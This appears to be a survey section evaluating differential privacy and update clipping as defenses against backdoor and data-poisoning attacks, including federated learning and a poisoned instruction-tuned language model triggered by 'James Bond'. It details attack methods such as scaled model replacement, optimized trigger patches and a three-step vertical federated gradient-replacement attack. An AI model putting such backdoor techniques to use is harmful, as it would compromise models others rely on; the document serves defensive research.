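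*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) tested loss filtering in ordinary training against poison whose gradients the attacker had optimized to match those of a chosen target image. Dropping the samples with the highest loss removed more clean images than effective poison, and the attack survived. No published experiment appears to have tested ranking samples by their loss under DP-SGD against backdoors that use blended triggers or correctly labeled poison.

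Other detectors do not assume that poisoned samples have a high loss. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) trains a model on the suspect data together with clean samples that have random labels. The random labels keep the model from learning the normal task, but it still learns the trigger, so the samples it fits correctly are the suspects. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) records each sample's loss after every pass and compares the whole curve with curves from samples known to be clean, so it can flag samples that the model learns unusually fast or unusually slowly. Both methods need a small set of trusted clean data, which Du and colleagues' method does not.

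### Removing the suspects and retraining

A developer has to decide how many samples to remove without knowing how many are poisoned. AUPR and AUROC don't reflect this difficulty because they average over all thresholds. Suppose 600 of the 60,000 MNIST images are poisoned. A developer who removes the top 0.5% deletes 300 images and leaves at least 300 poisoned ones. In Du and colleagues' ordinary training run, 300 were enough for an ASR of 47.85%. Removing the top 5% deletes at least 2,400 clean images.

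*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) observes that most robust detectors still need to know the exact share of bad data in advance. Modi and colleagues removed 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10 in their main tests, and described the number of samples removed per pass as arbitrary.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) carried out the removal and retraining, but without differential privacy. It fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples from ten tasks. One hundred of these examples were negative texts that contained the phrase "James Bond" and were falsely labeled positive. After ten passes over the data, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative test texts that contained the phrase.

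The paper's method for finding poisoned examples was to train a model for only two passes over the data and rank the examples by loss. Half of the poisoned examples were in the 6.3% with the highest loss. Removing that 6.3% and retraining cut the misclassification rate to 35.2% and lowered validation accuracy by 3.0%. Stopping the original training after two passes reduced the misclassification rate further, to 21.4%, but lowered accuracy by 4.5%.

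The results depended heavily on how long the model had been trained. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, so a developer would have had to remove 53.2% of the data to catch half of the poison. With a model that had not been fine-tuned, the developer would have had to remove 22.4%, because the loss was high on every example. DP-SGD might lengthen the period when this method is useful by slowing the learning of rare examples, but this experiment did not test that.

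Some outlier detection methods also use deliberately undertrained models. *ODIM* (2023) scores samples with generative models that have not fully fitted the data, and *ALTBI* (2024) takes a similar approach. Both papers include runs under DP-SGD with $\varepsilon$ up to about 10, and *ALTBI* reports that its method still detects outliers well. The papers use DP-SGD to protect the data, so these runs show only that detection can still work despite the noise. The runs do not test backdoors.

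### Privacy and computing time

Removing suspected samples can weaken the privacy guarantee. Du and colleagues point out that their method protects the data during training but not during detection, when the developer looks at individual losses. If the developer then retrains without DP-SGD, the final model has no guarantee either. Filtering can leak information even if the retraining is private. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that many poison filters remove a sample because of its relationship to other samples, so one person's record can affect whether another person's stays in the dataset. An attacker can exploit this to extract information.

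Modi and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each sample using only the sample itself and the privately trained model. They prove that if two datasets differ in one record, they still differ in at most one record after the filter removes the same number of samples from each. This holds for training algorithms that do not depend on the order of the data. DP-SGD keeps the same $\varepsilon$ with their filter as without it.

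DP-SGD also slows the search. Du and colleagues report that on V100 graphics cards in 2019, each pass through the data could take up to 80 times as long as in ordinary training. That figure is old, and *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that Google has since trained a large language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy. Leaving out the noise would save little time, because clipping still requires a separate gradient for every example.

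## Clipping client updates and adding a little noise at the server

In federated learning, the server receives only model updates, not training samples, so it cannot rank samples by loss. The simplest defense is therefore to limit the size of each update and add noise to the average. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) called this "weak" differential privacy (weak DP). It follows the same steps as central DP but adds much less noise than a privacy guarantee would need.

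### The procedure and its settings

In each round, the server collects updates $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m$ from $m$ randomly chosen clients. With a clipping bound $C$, Gaussian noise of a small standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate and equal weight for every client, the shared model changes from $w_t$ to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I).$$

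The server chooses the bound $C$ based on the norms of honest updates. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds, and they tried bounds of 3, 5 and 10. A lower bound restrains an attacker more, but it also shortens honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues decided against setting the bound at the median norm because this greatly reduced the model's accuracy. A practical bound is therefore higher than the norms of most honest updates, and an attacker can send an update with a norm as large as the bound.

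Keeping the clipping bound secret doesn't help much, because an attacker can train several ordinary models, measure how long their updates are, and assume the bound lies near the top of that range. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows the bound. They give no rule for choosing the amount of noise, but the amount they used limited the attack in their tests and left accuracy nearly unchanged.

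Clipping by the server also conflicts with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. Clients could instead prove cryptographically that their updates are within the bound, but in 2019 Sun and colleagues described doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

### Why epsilon becomes so large

Clipping each update to a bound of $C$ limits one client's effect on the average of $m$ updates to $C/m$. The noise multiplier is the noise's standard deviation $s$ divided by this limit, or $\sigma = ms/C$. Sun and colleagues used 30 clients per round, a bound of 5 and a standard deviation that was probably 0.025, which would give a noise multiplier of 0.15.

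The privacy loss of a result is the logarithm of how many times more likely that result is with a client's update than without it. For a small $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ must exceed this loss in nearly every training run. With Gaussian noise, the typical loss in a round the client takes part in is $1/(2\sigma^2)$, or about 22 here. Random selection lowers this to about 17.5, because an observer doesn't know which of the 3,383 clients took part.

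Privacy losses add up across rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, each client takes part about nine times, so the total is typically around 150 and $\varepsilon$ must be at least that large. A factor of $e^{150}$ sets no limit on what even one malicious client can achieve, so any protection has to come from the effect of clipping and noise on training.

### Fifty attackers among a thousand participants

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise in 2018 on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Each round had 1,000 participants. The malicious clients trained without clipping and then scaled their updates to fit within the clipping bound.

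The attack still worked when the attacker held at least 5% of the participants in a single round, or 50 clients. Some phrases worked much better than others. At a clipping bound of 15, five of the ten phrases dropped out of the test because their backdoored models exceeded the bound. The attack still reached an ASR of 25% with noise of 0.1. Tighter bounds and heavier noise stopped it but also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary text.

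Clipping hindered this attack more than noise did, because the attackers sent enough updates for their combined push to exceed the noise. Fifty malicious updates of length 15 that point the same way move the average of 1,000 updates by 0.75. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, the push is 7.5 times as large after one round. By the formula above, the noise multiplier in that case is 6.7, which is heavy noise even for central DP.

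Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to control 5% of devices because federated learning accepts untrusted devices. That is still a lot for a large phone network. Sun and colleagues mention federations of ten million devices or more, where 5% would be at least 500,000 phones. An attacker can succeed with somewhat fewer by waiting for a round that happens to select enough of them. With 4% of a large federation, the attacker gets 40 places in an average round and at least 50 in about 6% of rounds. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured ASR right after the attack, so these results are weak evidence of how long the backdoor would last under continued clipping and noise.

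In a separate test without clipping, they measured how large an update each phrase needs. Planting "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" took an update with a norm of 53.3. Changing "is" to the rarer word "tastes" cut the norm to 26.7, and changing the target to the more common word "amazing" cut it to 37.3. An attacker who faces a clipping bound therefore does better with an unusual trigger.

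### Sevens that should read as ones

Sun and colleagues questioned how serious the threat was under more realistic conditions. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people in the EMNIST dataset, with roughly 100 images per person. Each person was a client, and 30 clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read sevens by certain writers as ones, so the trigger was those writers' handwriting. The main experiments used 30 such writers and about 300 images.

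Their attacker used model replacement, adapted to the clipping bound. The malicious client trained on the false labels, repeatedly pulling its model back to within a small distance of the shared model, then multiplied the final difference between the two models by about 30 to offset the averaging. With a clipping bound of 3, that difference could be no larger than 0.1 before multiplication.

One malicious client took part in every round, which corresponds to control of 3.3% of all clients. A clipping bound of 3 nearly removed the backdoor, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop the attack alone, but adding noise at that bound weakened it, again with little loss of accuracy. Even without a defense, the attack became less successful when the attacker controlled less than 1% of clients. Naseri and colleagues later reproduced these experiments.

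The amount of noise is uncertain because the paper's text gives its variance as 0.025, while the label on the corresponding figure gives $\sigma = 0.025$, which normally means the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.158, more than six times as large. The noise multiplier would then be about 0.95 and, by a standard approximation, $\varepsilon$ would be in the low single digits over 1,000 rounds. That would be a meaningful privacy guarantee, which does not fit the description of the defense as weak, so the figure is more likely to be right.

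The paper is also unclear about whether the server adds the noise before or after averaging. Adding it to each of the 30 updates before averaging makes the noise in the average about 5.5 times smaller than adding it afterwards. Anyone who copies the value 0.025 should settle both points first.

Honest clients may have helped the defense. Sun and colleagues allowed them to hold correctly labeled sevens in the targeted handwriting, and point out that such examples can correct the attacked model. With 30 targeted writers, at most about 30 of the 3,383 clients held these examples, so on average one of these clients took part about every four rounds. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, by contrast, only the attacker had images with the trigger feature. Such corrections may also explain why so little noise helped. With a noise multiplier of 0.15, one malicious update at the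 clipping bound is still more than six times as large as the noise in its direction, so the noise cannot have hidden it. The noise may instead have disturbed a backdoor that honest updates were already weakening.

Sun and colleagues also warned that their attack might not be the strongest possible within a given bound, especially if the attacker can plan over many rounds.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

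*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested backdoors that honest clients' data would not correct. The attacker chose inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely appear in anyone's data. For CIFAR-10, the attacker labeled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck". For EMNIST, the attacker labeled sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as "1". This is the same digit swap as in the earlier experiment, but honest clients have no such sevens to correct it.

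To test whether the absence of rare inputs from honest clients' data mattered, Wang and colleagues gave those clients some of the inputs with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest clients' share of these inputs grew, but it remained relatively strong when they held half.

A theorem in the paper links the size of the necessary update to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change that misleads an ordinary model. Suppose that changes of length at most $r$ would make the model give the attacker's label to each of $n$ backdoor inputs. Under certain conditions, the attacker can get the same result with the original inputs by changing the weights of a single layer from $W$ to $W'$, where

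$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\rho}.$$

The number $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's inputs, and it is small when the layer receives nearly the same input for some of the examples. If it is easy to make ordinary models give wrong outputs, $r$ is small, and so is the update that plants the backdoor. A matching lower bound on the size of that update grows as the backdoor inputs get closer to clean ones, which gives an attacker a reason to pick rare inputs.

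However, the theorem applies only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are clean and backdoor examples combined, which is rarely the case for a full training set. It shows that a small backdoor update can exist but does not estimate its size for a real model.

The experiments tested whether such updates could stay within a realistic norm bound. The CIFAR-10 experiment had 200 clients, with ten participating per round, and the attacker took part once every ten rounds. The server clipped updates to a norm of at most 2. During training, the attacker kept the malicious model within a distance of 2 from the shared model, so clipping did not change the update. When the attacker also scaled the update, it kept the distance before scaling to at most 0.1.

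With this tuning, the attack got past every defense in the comparison, including clipping and weak DP with noise between 0.001 and 0.005. A simpler attacker, who only poisoned data and trained normally, produced larger updates. Clipping slowed this attacker, but the backdoor still built up over repeated rounds.

In another CIFAR-10 test, ten honest clients held Southwest planes with the correct label. More noise weakened the backdoor, but it also lowered accuracy on the whole test set and on ordinary airplanes, and lowered it further on the correctly labeled Southwest planes. Noise strong enough to remove the backdoor also removed what the model had learned from the honest clients' rare examples. In a real federation, clients with unusual data, such as uncommon handwriting, would lose the most accuracy.

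### Triggers optimized for the model

Other attackers improve the trigger instead of manipulating the update. An arbitrary trigger patch works only after the malicious client changes the model a good deal, but a smaller change is enough if the attacker first adjusts the patch until it misleads the current model.

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack of this kind by a single malicious client among 100. The server selected ten clients in each of the attack's 50 rounds, so it would select the malicious client about five times. Before poisoning its data, the malicious client makes several copies of the shared model and trains each one a little differently to imitate the variety among honest clients. It then optimizes a five-by-five-pixel patch to work on all the copies. It also limits the size and spread of the patch's pixel values, which made the norms of the copies'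 updates smaller and more uniform in the paper's measurements.

The weak DP defense used a clipping bound of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015. The table gives ASR on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten rounds after the attack ended. Neurotoxin is an older attack that uses a fixed trigger and places the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change. A3FL optimizes its trigger against the shared model.

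| Attack | Malicious clients | No defense | Clipping at 1 | Clipping at 1, with noise | Clipping at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.5% | 3.35% | 1.67% | 0.53% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.2% | 99.24% | 97.46% | 23.69% |
| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79.36% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.64% |

Clipping updates at 1 stopped the fixed-trigger attack but had no effect on the optimized triggers. Adding noise lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by less than two percentage points in every row of the table. With ten clients per round, the noise multiplier is only 0.015, so a single malicious update at the bound moves the average 67 times as far in its own direction as the noise does. Tightening the bound to 0.1 lowered ASR more than the noise did, but a single client running DOPA still reached 90.64%.

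The attack also succeeded under weak DP in other conditions. ASR was 100% when data differed much more between clients, 100% with a different network, and 91.31% on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 200 classes. Compared with the same defended training without an attack, average clean accuracy over the 50 rounds was 3.48% lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.03% higher on TinyImageNet. These differences measure the attack's effect on accuracy and don't show how much the clipping and noise lowered it. The CIFAR-10 drop was the largest under any defense in the study, and a server that tracks accuracy closely might detect it. All the runs used a single random seed.

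Part of the ASR does not come from poisoned updates. Qin and colleagues tested a finished DOPA patch on a CIFAR-10 model that had never received a malicious update and had 92.21% accuracy on clean images. The model assigned the target label to 50.38% of the patched images. Limiting updates cannot lower this rate, because the patch exploits a weakness that ordinary models already have. Weak DP is more fairly judged by how much of the rise from about 50% to 100% it prevented, and in this test it prevented none.

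Noise had some effect after the attack ended. When Qin and colleagues left out the step that limits the patch's pixel values, the backdoor faded under weak DP after about 300 rounds. A test that stops ten rounds after the attack would not show this.

*Venomancer* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2024) reports that its attack also withstands norm clipping and weak DP. The attacker trains a small network to produce a nearly invisible pattern for each image, and can choose the target label after training. Two of the 100 clients are malicious, but by default both are among the ten clients in each round, so the attacker supplies a fifth of all updates. If clients were selected at random, the attacker would supply 2% on average.

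### One large update or many ordinary ones

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) ran several attacks under the same conditions. Its results cover clipping without added noise. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the server randomly selected ten of 100 clients per round. For FEMNIST, a version of EMNIST with letters as well as digits, it randomly selected 30 of 3,550. The attacker controlled 10% of clients and poisoned 20 of the 64 images in each of their training batches.

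In one test, the malicious clients took part in a single round and scaled up their updates. Clipping the norm of each update lowered the attack success rate from 99.4% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.5% on handwritten characters. This confirms that norm clipping stops the original form of model replacement.

In the main test, malicious clients sent unscaled updates whenever the server selected them during 300 rounds. The table gives ASR averaged over the last 30 of those rounds.

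| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defense | CIFAR-10, clipping | FEMNIST, no defense | FEMNIST, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Patch split among clients | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| IBA | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Clipping clearly helped only against the split patch on CIFAR-10, where each malicious client trains on a fragment of the trigger. On FEMNIST it did not usefully weaken any attack. Dao and colleagues explain that with a low poisoning rate, malicious updates differ only subtly from honest ones, so defenses that look for extreme values have little to detect. The fixed patch here is no more sophisticated than the one in *BadNets*, so an attacker with enough clients can get past clipping without optimizing the trigger or knowing the clipping bound.

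These results are less favorable than those of Sun and colleagues on similar handwriting data. Much of the reason may be that the attacker controlled 10% of clients instead of 3.3%, and that honest clients had no correctly labeled images with the patch. IBA, which trains a network to generate its triggers, also benefits from the weakness that DOPA exploits. On CIFAR-10, optimized triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% before the attacker had poisoned anything.

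On CIFAR-10, clipping shortened how long the fixed-patch backdoor lasted after the attack ended. Its ASR stayed above 50% for 127 rounds with clipping, compared with 263 rounds without a defense. For A3FL and IBA, ASR stayed above 50% for practically all of the 300 rounds after the attack, with or without clipping.

The server's learning rate also affects how long a backdoor lasts. In undefended training, the fixed patch took hold and faded more slowly at a low rate of 0.1, and more quickly at a high rate. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise, although they used 0.1 in their tests of defenses.

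Clipping reduces accuracy and speed only slightly. In training without attackers, it lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 73.3% and raised the time to combine one round of updates from 0.35 to 0.40 seconds. A server can reasonably use clipping against scaled updates, but it needs another defense against clients that send poisoned updates of ordinary size.

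## Federated training with full central or local differential privacy

Weak DP adds too little noise for a useful privacy guarantee. A federation can instead add enough noise to reach a small $\varepsilon$, either at the server (central DP) or on each client (local DP). The extra noise lowers accuracy, so it is worth adding as a backdoor defense only if it stops attacks that clipping alone does not. Naseri and colleagues compared all of these options on four tasks.

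### Choosing who adds the noise

Central DP requires clients to trust the server, while local DP requires the server to trust every client, including malicious ones, to run DP-SGD as instructed. Xie and colleagues consider trusting the clients realistic when devices run a fixed training program and the attacker can change only the data.

Xie and colleagues also note that, at a given $\varepsilon$, central DP's guarantee covers both whole clients and single records, while local DP's covers only single records.

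Central DP needs many clients per round to keep the model accurate. With a clipping bound of $C$, a noise multiplier of $z$ and $m$ clients, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of $zC/m$. If each client instead added enough noise to hide its whole update, the standard deviation would be $zC/\sqrt{m}$, or about five times as much with 24 clients. *Your Privacy My Cloak* mentions this client-level form of local DP but does not test it. Running DP-SGD on each client avoids some of this noise by protecting only single records. It suits a few hospitals or banks with large datasets, while central DP suits a large network of phones.

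### The two algorithms

In Naseri and colleagues' version of local differential privacy, each selected client runs DP-SGD for several passes through its own data and returns its model. The server then averages the models, giving more weight to clients with more data.

Central DP follows the same steps as weak DP but adds more noise. After each round, the server also uses the moments accountant to update the total privacy loss, and it stops training once that total reaches the privacy budget.

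The paper's pseudocode for central DP has the clients do the clipping, but the text assigns it to the server. To protect against backdoors, the server should do it, because a malicious client can skip its own clipping. The pseudocode also sets the noise's standard deviation to $zS/q$, where $S$ is the clipping bound and $q$ is the share of clients in a round. With the paper's values for handwritten digits, this is 750 for every weight, which would make any model useless. The formula presumably omits a division by the 2,400 clients, which would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.31.

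Even an attacker that follows the protocol can move its model further under local DP than under central DP. In the digit experiment, each client had 100 images and made five passes over them in batches of 20, or 25 steps per round. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a clipping bound of 5, its clipped gradients could move its model a distance of up to 12.5, compared with 3 under central DP at $\varepsilon = 3$.

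### One attacker in every round

The first set of experiments reproduced the setup of Sun and colleagues and extended it to other tasks. One client in every round was malicious and used model replacement. Training lasted 300 rounds, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | 2,400 | 24 | Images with a white bottom-right pixel become "0" |
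| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 10 | Red cars become "cat" |
| Reddit next-word prediction | 51,548 | About 10 | Three sentences about London end in chosen words |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 660,120 | About 99 | Tweets with "I feel great" become negative |

The next table gives the results on EMNIST. The clipping bound applies to each example's gradient for local DP and to a client's whole update for the other defenses. Naseri and colleagues give two different accuracies for local DP at $\varepsilon = 3$.

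| Defense | Clipping bound | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 88% | 92% |
| Norm bounding | 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Norm bounding | 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Weak DP | 5 | 16% | About 90% |
| Local DP, ε = 3 | 5 | 10% | 62% or 69% |
| Local DP, ε = 7.5 | 5 | 47% | 82% |
| Central DP, ε = 3 | 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Central DP, ε = 8 | 5 | 38% | 83% |

Naseri and colleagues state in their abstract that both forms of DP defend "more effectively than other robustness defenses". This holds at the stricter budgets when they are compared with weak DP or a norm bound of 5. At the looser budgets, the ASR was 47% with local DP and 38% with central DP, far above the 16% with weak DP, and both were also less accurate than weak DP.

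The claim looks even weaker when compared with a norm bound of 3, which the paper's introduction leaves out of its summary. Clipping at 3 without noise cut ASR to 7% and kept accuracy at about 90%. Local DP at $\varepsilon = 3$ had a higher ASR and lower accuracy. Central DP at $\varepsilon = 3$ used the same clipping bound, so the difference came from its noise, which lowered ASR by one more point and accuracy by about 12 points.

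With the looser central budget, which used a clipping bound of 5, the ASR was 38%, almost the same as the 37% from clipping at 5 alone. In both pairs, the clipping bound explains nearly all of the protection. The bound changed along with $\varepsilon$, so a developer who saw only the two values of $\varepsilon$ would wrongly credit the stricter privacy budget.

Weak DP does not fit this explanation. Its small amount of noise cut ASR from 37% to 16% at a bound of 5, but central DP, which should add more noise, did not lower it at the same bound. The paper does not explain the difference. Some of the difference may be chance, since the written results give no spread across the five runs.

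### Photographs, Reddit posts and tweets

Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy. The Reddit ASR is an average over the three sentences, and a dash means the paper's text gives no number.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | Reddit | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 84% | 81%, 19% | 95%, 80% |
| Norm bounding | 26%, unchanged | 64%, 20% | 43%, unchanged |
| Weak DP | 14%, – | 57%, 17% | 35%, – |
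| Local DP, stricter budget | 10%, 67% | 48%, 15% | 20%, 58% |
| Central DP, stricter budget | 8%, 78% | 43%, 16% | 15%, 55% |

The stricter budgets gave the lowest ASR on all three tasks, with an $\varepsilon$ of 2.5 to 2.8 on CIFAR-10, 1.2 to 1.7 on Reddit and 1.9 to 2.2 on Sentiment140. At looser budgets, CIFAR-10 showed the same reversal as EMNIST. Local DP at $\varepsilon = 7$ left an ASR of 43% and central DP at $\varepsilon = 6$ left 48%, both higher than with clipping alone.

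On Reddit, the backdoor still worked more than 40% of the time under the strictest privacy budget. Accuracy fell by three or four percentage points, which Naseri and colleagues describe as very small. But the undefended model predicted only 19% of words correctly, so the private models lost between a sixth and a fifth of the correct predictions.

The Sentiment140 results are weaker evidence than they look. The task is to label tweets as positive or negative, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and the private models reached only 55% and 58% accuracy. A model this inaccurate is of little use even if it has no backdoor.

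### Whether the budgets match the settings

The reported values of $\varepsilon$ are hard to reconcile with the settings in the paper's appendix. For local DP on EMNIST, the appendix lists the same clipping bound for both budgets, with a noise level of 0.8 for $\varepsilon = 3$ and 0.1 for $\varepsilon = 7.5$. Over the same number of steps, cutting the noise to an eighth raises $\varepsilon$ at least eightfold, so if the first budget is right, the second should be at least 24.

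The noise in the central DP experiment on Reddit was probably much smaller than the listed settings imply. The appendix lists a clipping bound of 10 and a noise multiplier of 1. With about ten clients per round, the server would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1 to each of the model's 10 million weights in each of 300 rounds. That much noise should prevent the model from learning anything, yet accuracy fell by only three points. McMahan and colleagues needed about 5,000 users per round to keep their private next-word predictor accurate.

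The central guarantee also assumes that the server picks clients at random, so that any one EMNIST client takes part in about three of the 300 rounds. In the experiment, however, an attacker took part in every round. For a single client that always takes part, a noise multiplier of 2.5 gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 50 by a standard approximation, so the stated $\varepsilon$ of 3 does not bound this attacker's influence. This is another reason to attribute the low ASR to clipping.

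### More attackers

The second set of experiments raised the share of malicious clients. On EMNIST and CIFAR-10, all 100 clients took part in every round. On Reddit and Sentiment140, the server picked 100 clients per round. Where the paper's text specifies a budget for local or central DP, it is the stricter one. In the table below, every client, including the attackers, followed the local DP procedure. The paper's text reports different defenses at different shares of attackers, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. The Reddit figures are again averages over three sentences.

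| Task | Malicious clients | No defense | Norm bounding | Weak DP | Local DP | Central DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 10% | 67% | – | – | – | 20% |
| EMNIST | 30% | 97% | – | – | 35% | – |
| EMNIST | 50% | 98% | 47% | 42% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 58% | – | – | 36% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 85% | 68% | 60% | – | – |
| Reddit | 5% | 79% | 59% | 55% | 49% | – |
| Reddit | 10% | 82% | – | – | – | 46% |
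| Sentiment140 | 20% | – | 60% | – | 38% | – |
| Sentiment140 | 30% | – | – | 57% | – | 35% |

Where the table allows a comparison, full DP had a lower attack success rate than norm bounding or weak DP, but also lower accuracy. On EMNIST, accuracy was about 70% under local DP with 30 attackers, 82% under central DP with 10, and 91% under norm bounding with 50.

Every defense protected less as the number of attackers grew. With central DP on EMNIST, ASR was 6% with one attacker among 24 clients and 20% with ten among 100. On CIFAR-10, attackers made up 10% of each round in both sets of experiments, but ASR under central DP rose from 8% with one attacker among ten clients to 30% with ten among 100. The undefended attack was weaker in the larger group, so group size alone does not explain the rise.

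This may be because central noise shrinks as the number of clients grows. With either ten or 100 clients, attackers at the clipping bound can together move the average by $C/10$, but the noise in the average falls from $zC/10$ with ten clients to $zC/100$ with 100. At the same noise multiplier, the attackers' push is therefore ten times as large relative to the noise with 100 clients. More clients per round make central DP more accurate, but not safer if the attackers' share stays the same.

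Ordinary accuracy gave little warning of these attacks. Even with 90 malicious clients among 100, the undefended EMNIST model was still about 88% accurate.

Naseri and colleagues also let the attackers skip the noise while honest clients ran DP-SGD. ASR was then higher than with no defense. With 30 attackers, accuracy fell from about 96% to 76% on EMNIST and from about 90% to 73% on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to clipping and noise restricting what honest clients can learn, which gives unrestricted clients more influence on the average. Local DP is therefore not a reliable defense against backdoors when the server cannot check whether clients add the noise.

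### What the noise buys in privacy

The case for full DP is stronger when a federation also needs privacy. Naseri and colleagues tested membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data. Random guesses are right half the time. Four clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and one of them attacked the others by manipulating its updates.

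| Defense | Correct membership guesses | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 82% |
| Norm bounding | 74% | 81% |
| Weak DP | 71% | 76% |
| Local DP, ε = 8.6 | 55% | 68% |
| Central DP, ε = 5.8 | 52% | 69% |

Clipping and weak DP barely hindered this attack, while full DP reduced its accuracy almost to that of random guessing. Local DP also protected clients from a malicious server, reducing the server's accuracy from 91% to 53%. Central DP cannot provide this protection because it requires clients to trust the server.

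Neither local nor central DP stopped property inference, in which the attacker learns a general fact about another client's data. In the test, the clients trained a model to recognize gender in photographs of faces, and the attacker tried to infer race. With ten clients, the attacker's AUROC was 0.87 without a defense, 0.86 under local DP and 0.85 under central DP. Tightening the central privacy budget to 4.7 cut the gender model's accuracy to 57%, not far above guessing.

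### Other tests of central DP

Naseri and colleagues compared DP only with norm bounding and weak DP. Xie and colleagues compared client-level DP with six aggregation rules designed to resist malicious clients, including Krum, which keeps updates that lie close to others. On CIFAR-10, with up to ten malicious clients, their method was about as accurate under attack as these rules, and sometimes more so. However, it combines the predictions of many separately trained models, so an ordinary federation with one private model may do worse.

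Xie and colleagues also varied how much attackers scaled up their updates. Factors of 1, 50 and 100 gave nearly the same average loss on the attacker's task. They attribute this to clipping, an explanation that agrees with the EMNIST results.

In 2026, *Your Privacy My Cloak* tested central noise against malicious clients that coordinate their updates. On MNIST, stronger noise cut ASR from 99.91% to 42.45%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 88.24% to 11.18%. Random guessing among ten digits would be about 10% accurate, so the lower ASR doesn't show that the defense worked.

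The test put central DP at a disadvantage because honest clients were already running DP-SGD. Their updates carried both that noise and the server's, while the attackers' coordinated noise canceled out in the average. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test central DP alone, at a stated client-level budget, against current backdoor attacks.

### When organizations hold different features

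In all of these experiments, each client holds complete examples, whereas in feature-partitioned learning the parties hold different information about the same people. A bank might know who repaid a loan, while an online shop knows what those customers bought. Liu, Yi and Chen (2020), in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning*, studied backdoors in this setting and found noise more effective than clipping.

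Only one party, called the active party, has the labels. For each example, the other parties send it the outputs of their partial models. The active party combines these into a prediction, computes the gradient of the error with respect to the combined output, and sends that gradient back so that the others can update their models.

The attacker has no labels, but it knows one clean example that belongs to the target class. It plants the backdoor in three steps:

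1. It records the gradient that the active party returns for the known example.
2. For each example with the trigger, it replaces the returned gradient with the recorded one, multiplied by 10, and updates its own model.
3. If the active party also has layers to train, the attacker sends random values for the triggered examples during training, so that those layers cannot learn to correct the backdoor.

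On MNIST, the attacker held the bottom half of each image and marked four pixels in 600 of the 60,000 training images. Adding a trainable layer at the active party stopped this attack. The same layer did not stop the attack on NUS-WIDE, a collection of photographs with text tags, where the attacker held the text features and used one of them as the trigger. The target label was "buildings", and fewer than 1% of examples carried the trigger.

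Liu and colleagues then added Gaussian or Laplace noise to the exchanged messages on NUS-WIDE, repeating the experiment 20 times. Noise with a variance above 0.05 clearly weakened the backdoor but also lowered accuracy on the main task. They report that clipping was less effective than noise, but give no figures for clipping and no value of $\varepsilon$.

This may be because the attacker applies the gradient to its own model, so it can undo any shrinking from clipping by choosing a larger multiplier. It can't do this in ordinary federated learning, where the server clips the malicious update just before using it. Clipping also preserves the gradient's direction, which the attacker copies. Noise corrupts the recorded direction, and a larger multiplier enlarges the noise along with the gradient.

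Gradient sparsification gave a better tradeoff than noise. The active party sends only the largest gradient values and saves the rest to add to later messages. This weakened the NUS-WIDE backdoor without lowering main-task accuracy, but it gives no differential privacy guarantee.

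## Malicious clients that skip the noise or are hidden by it

Under local DP, the server cannot directly check that a client added its noise. The noise is meant to hide the original update from the server, so the server cannot compare the two versions. A malicious client has good reason to leave the noise out, since Naseri and colleagues found that the attack success rate is higher when only honest clients add noise than when no client does.

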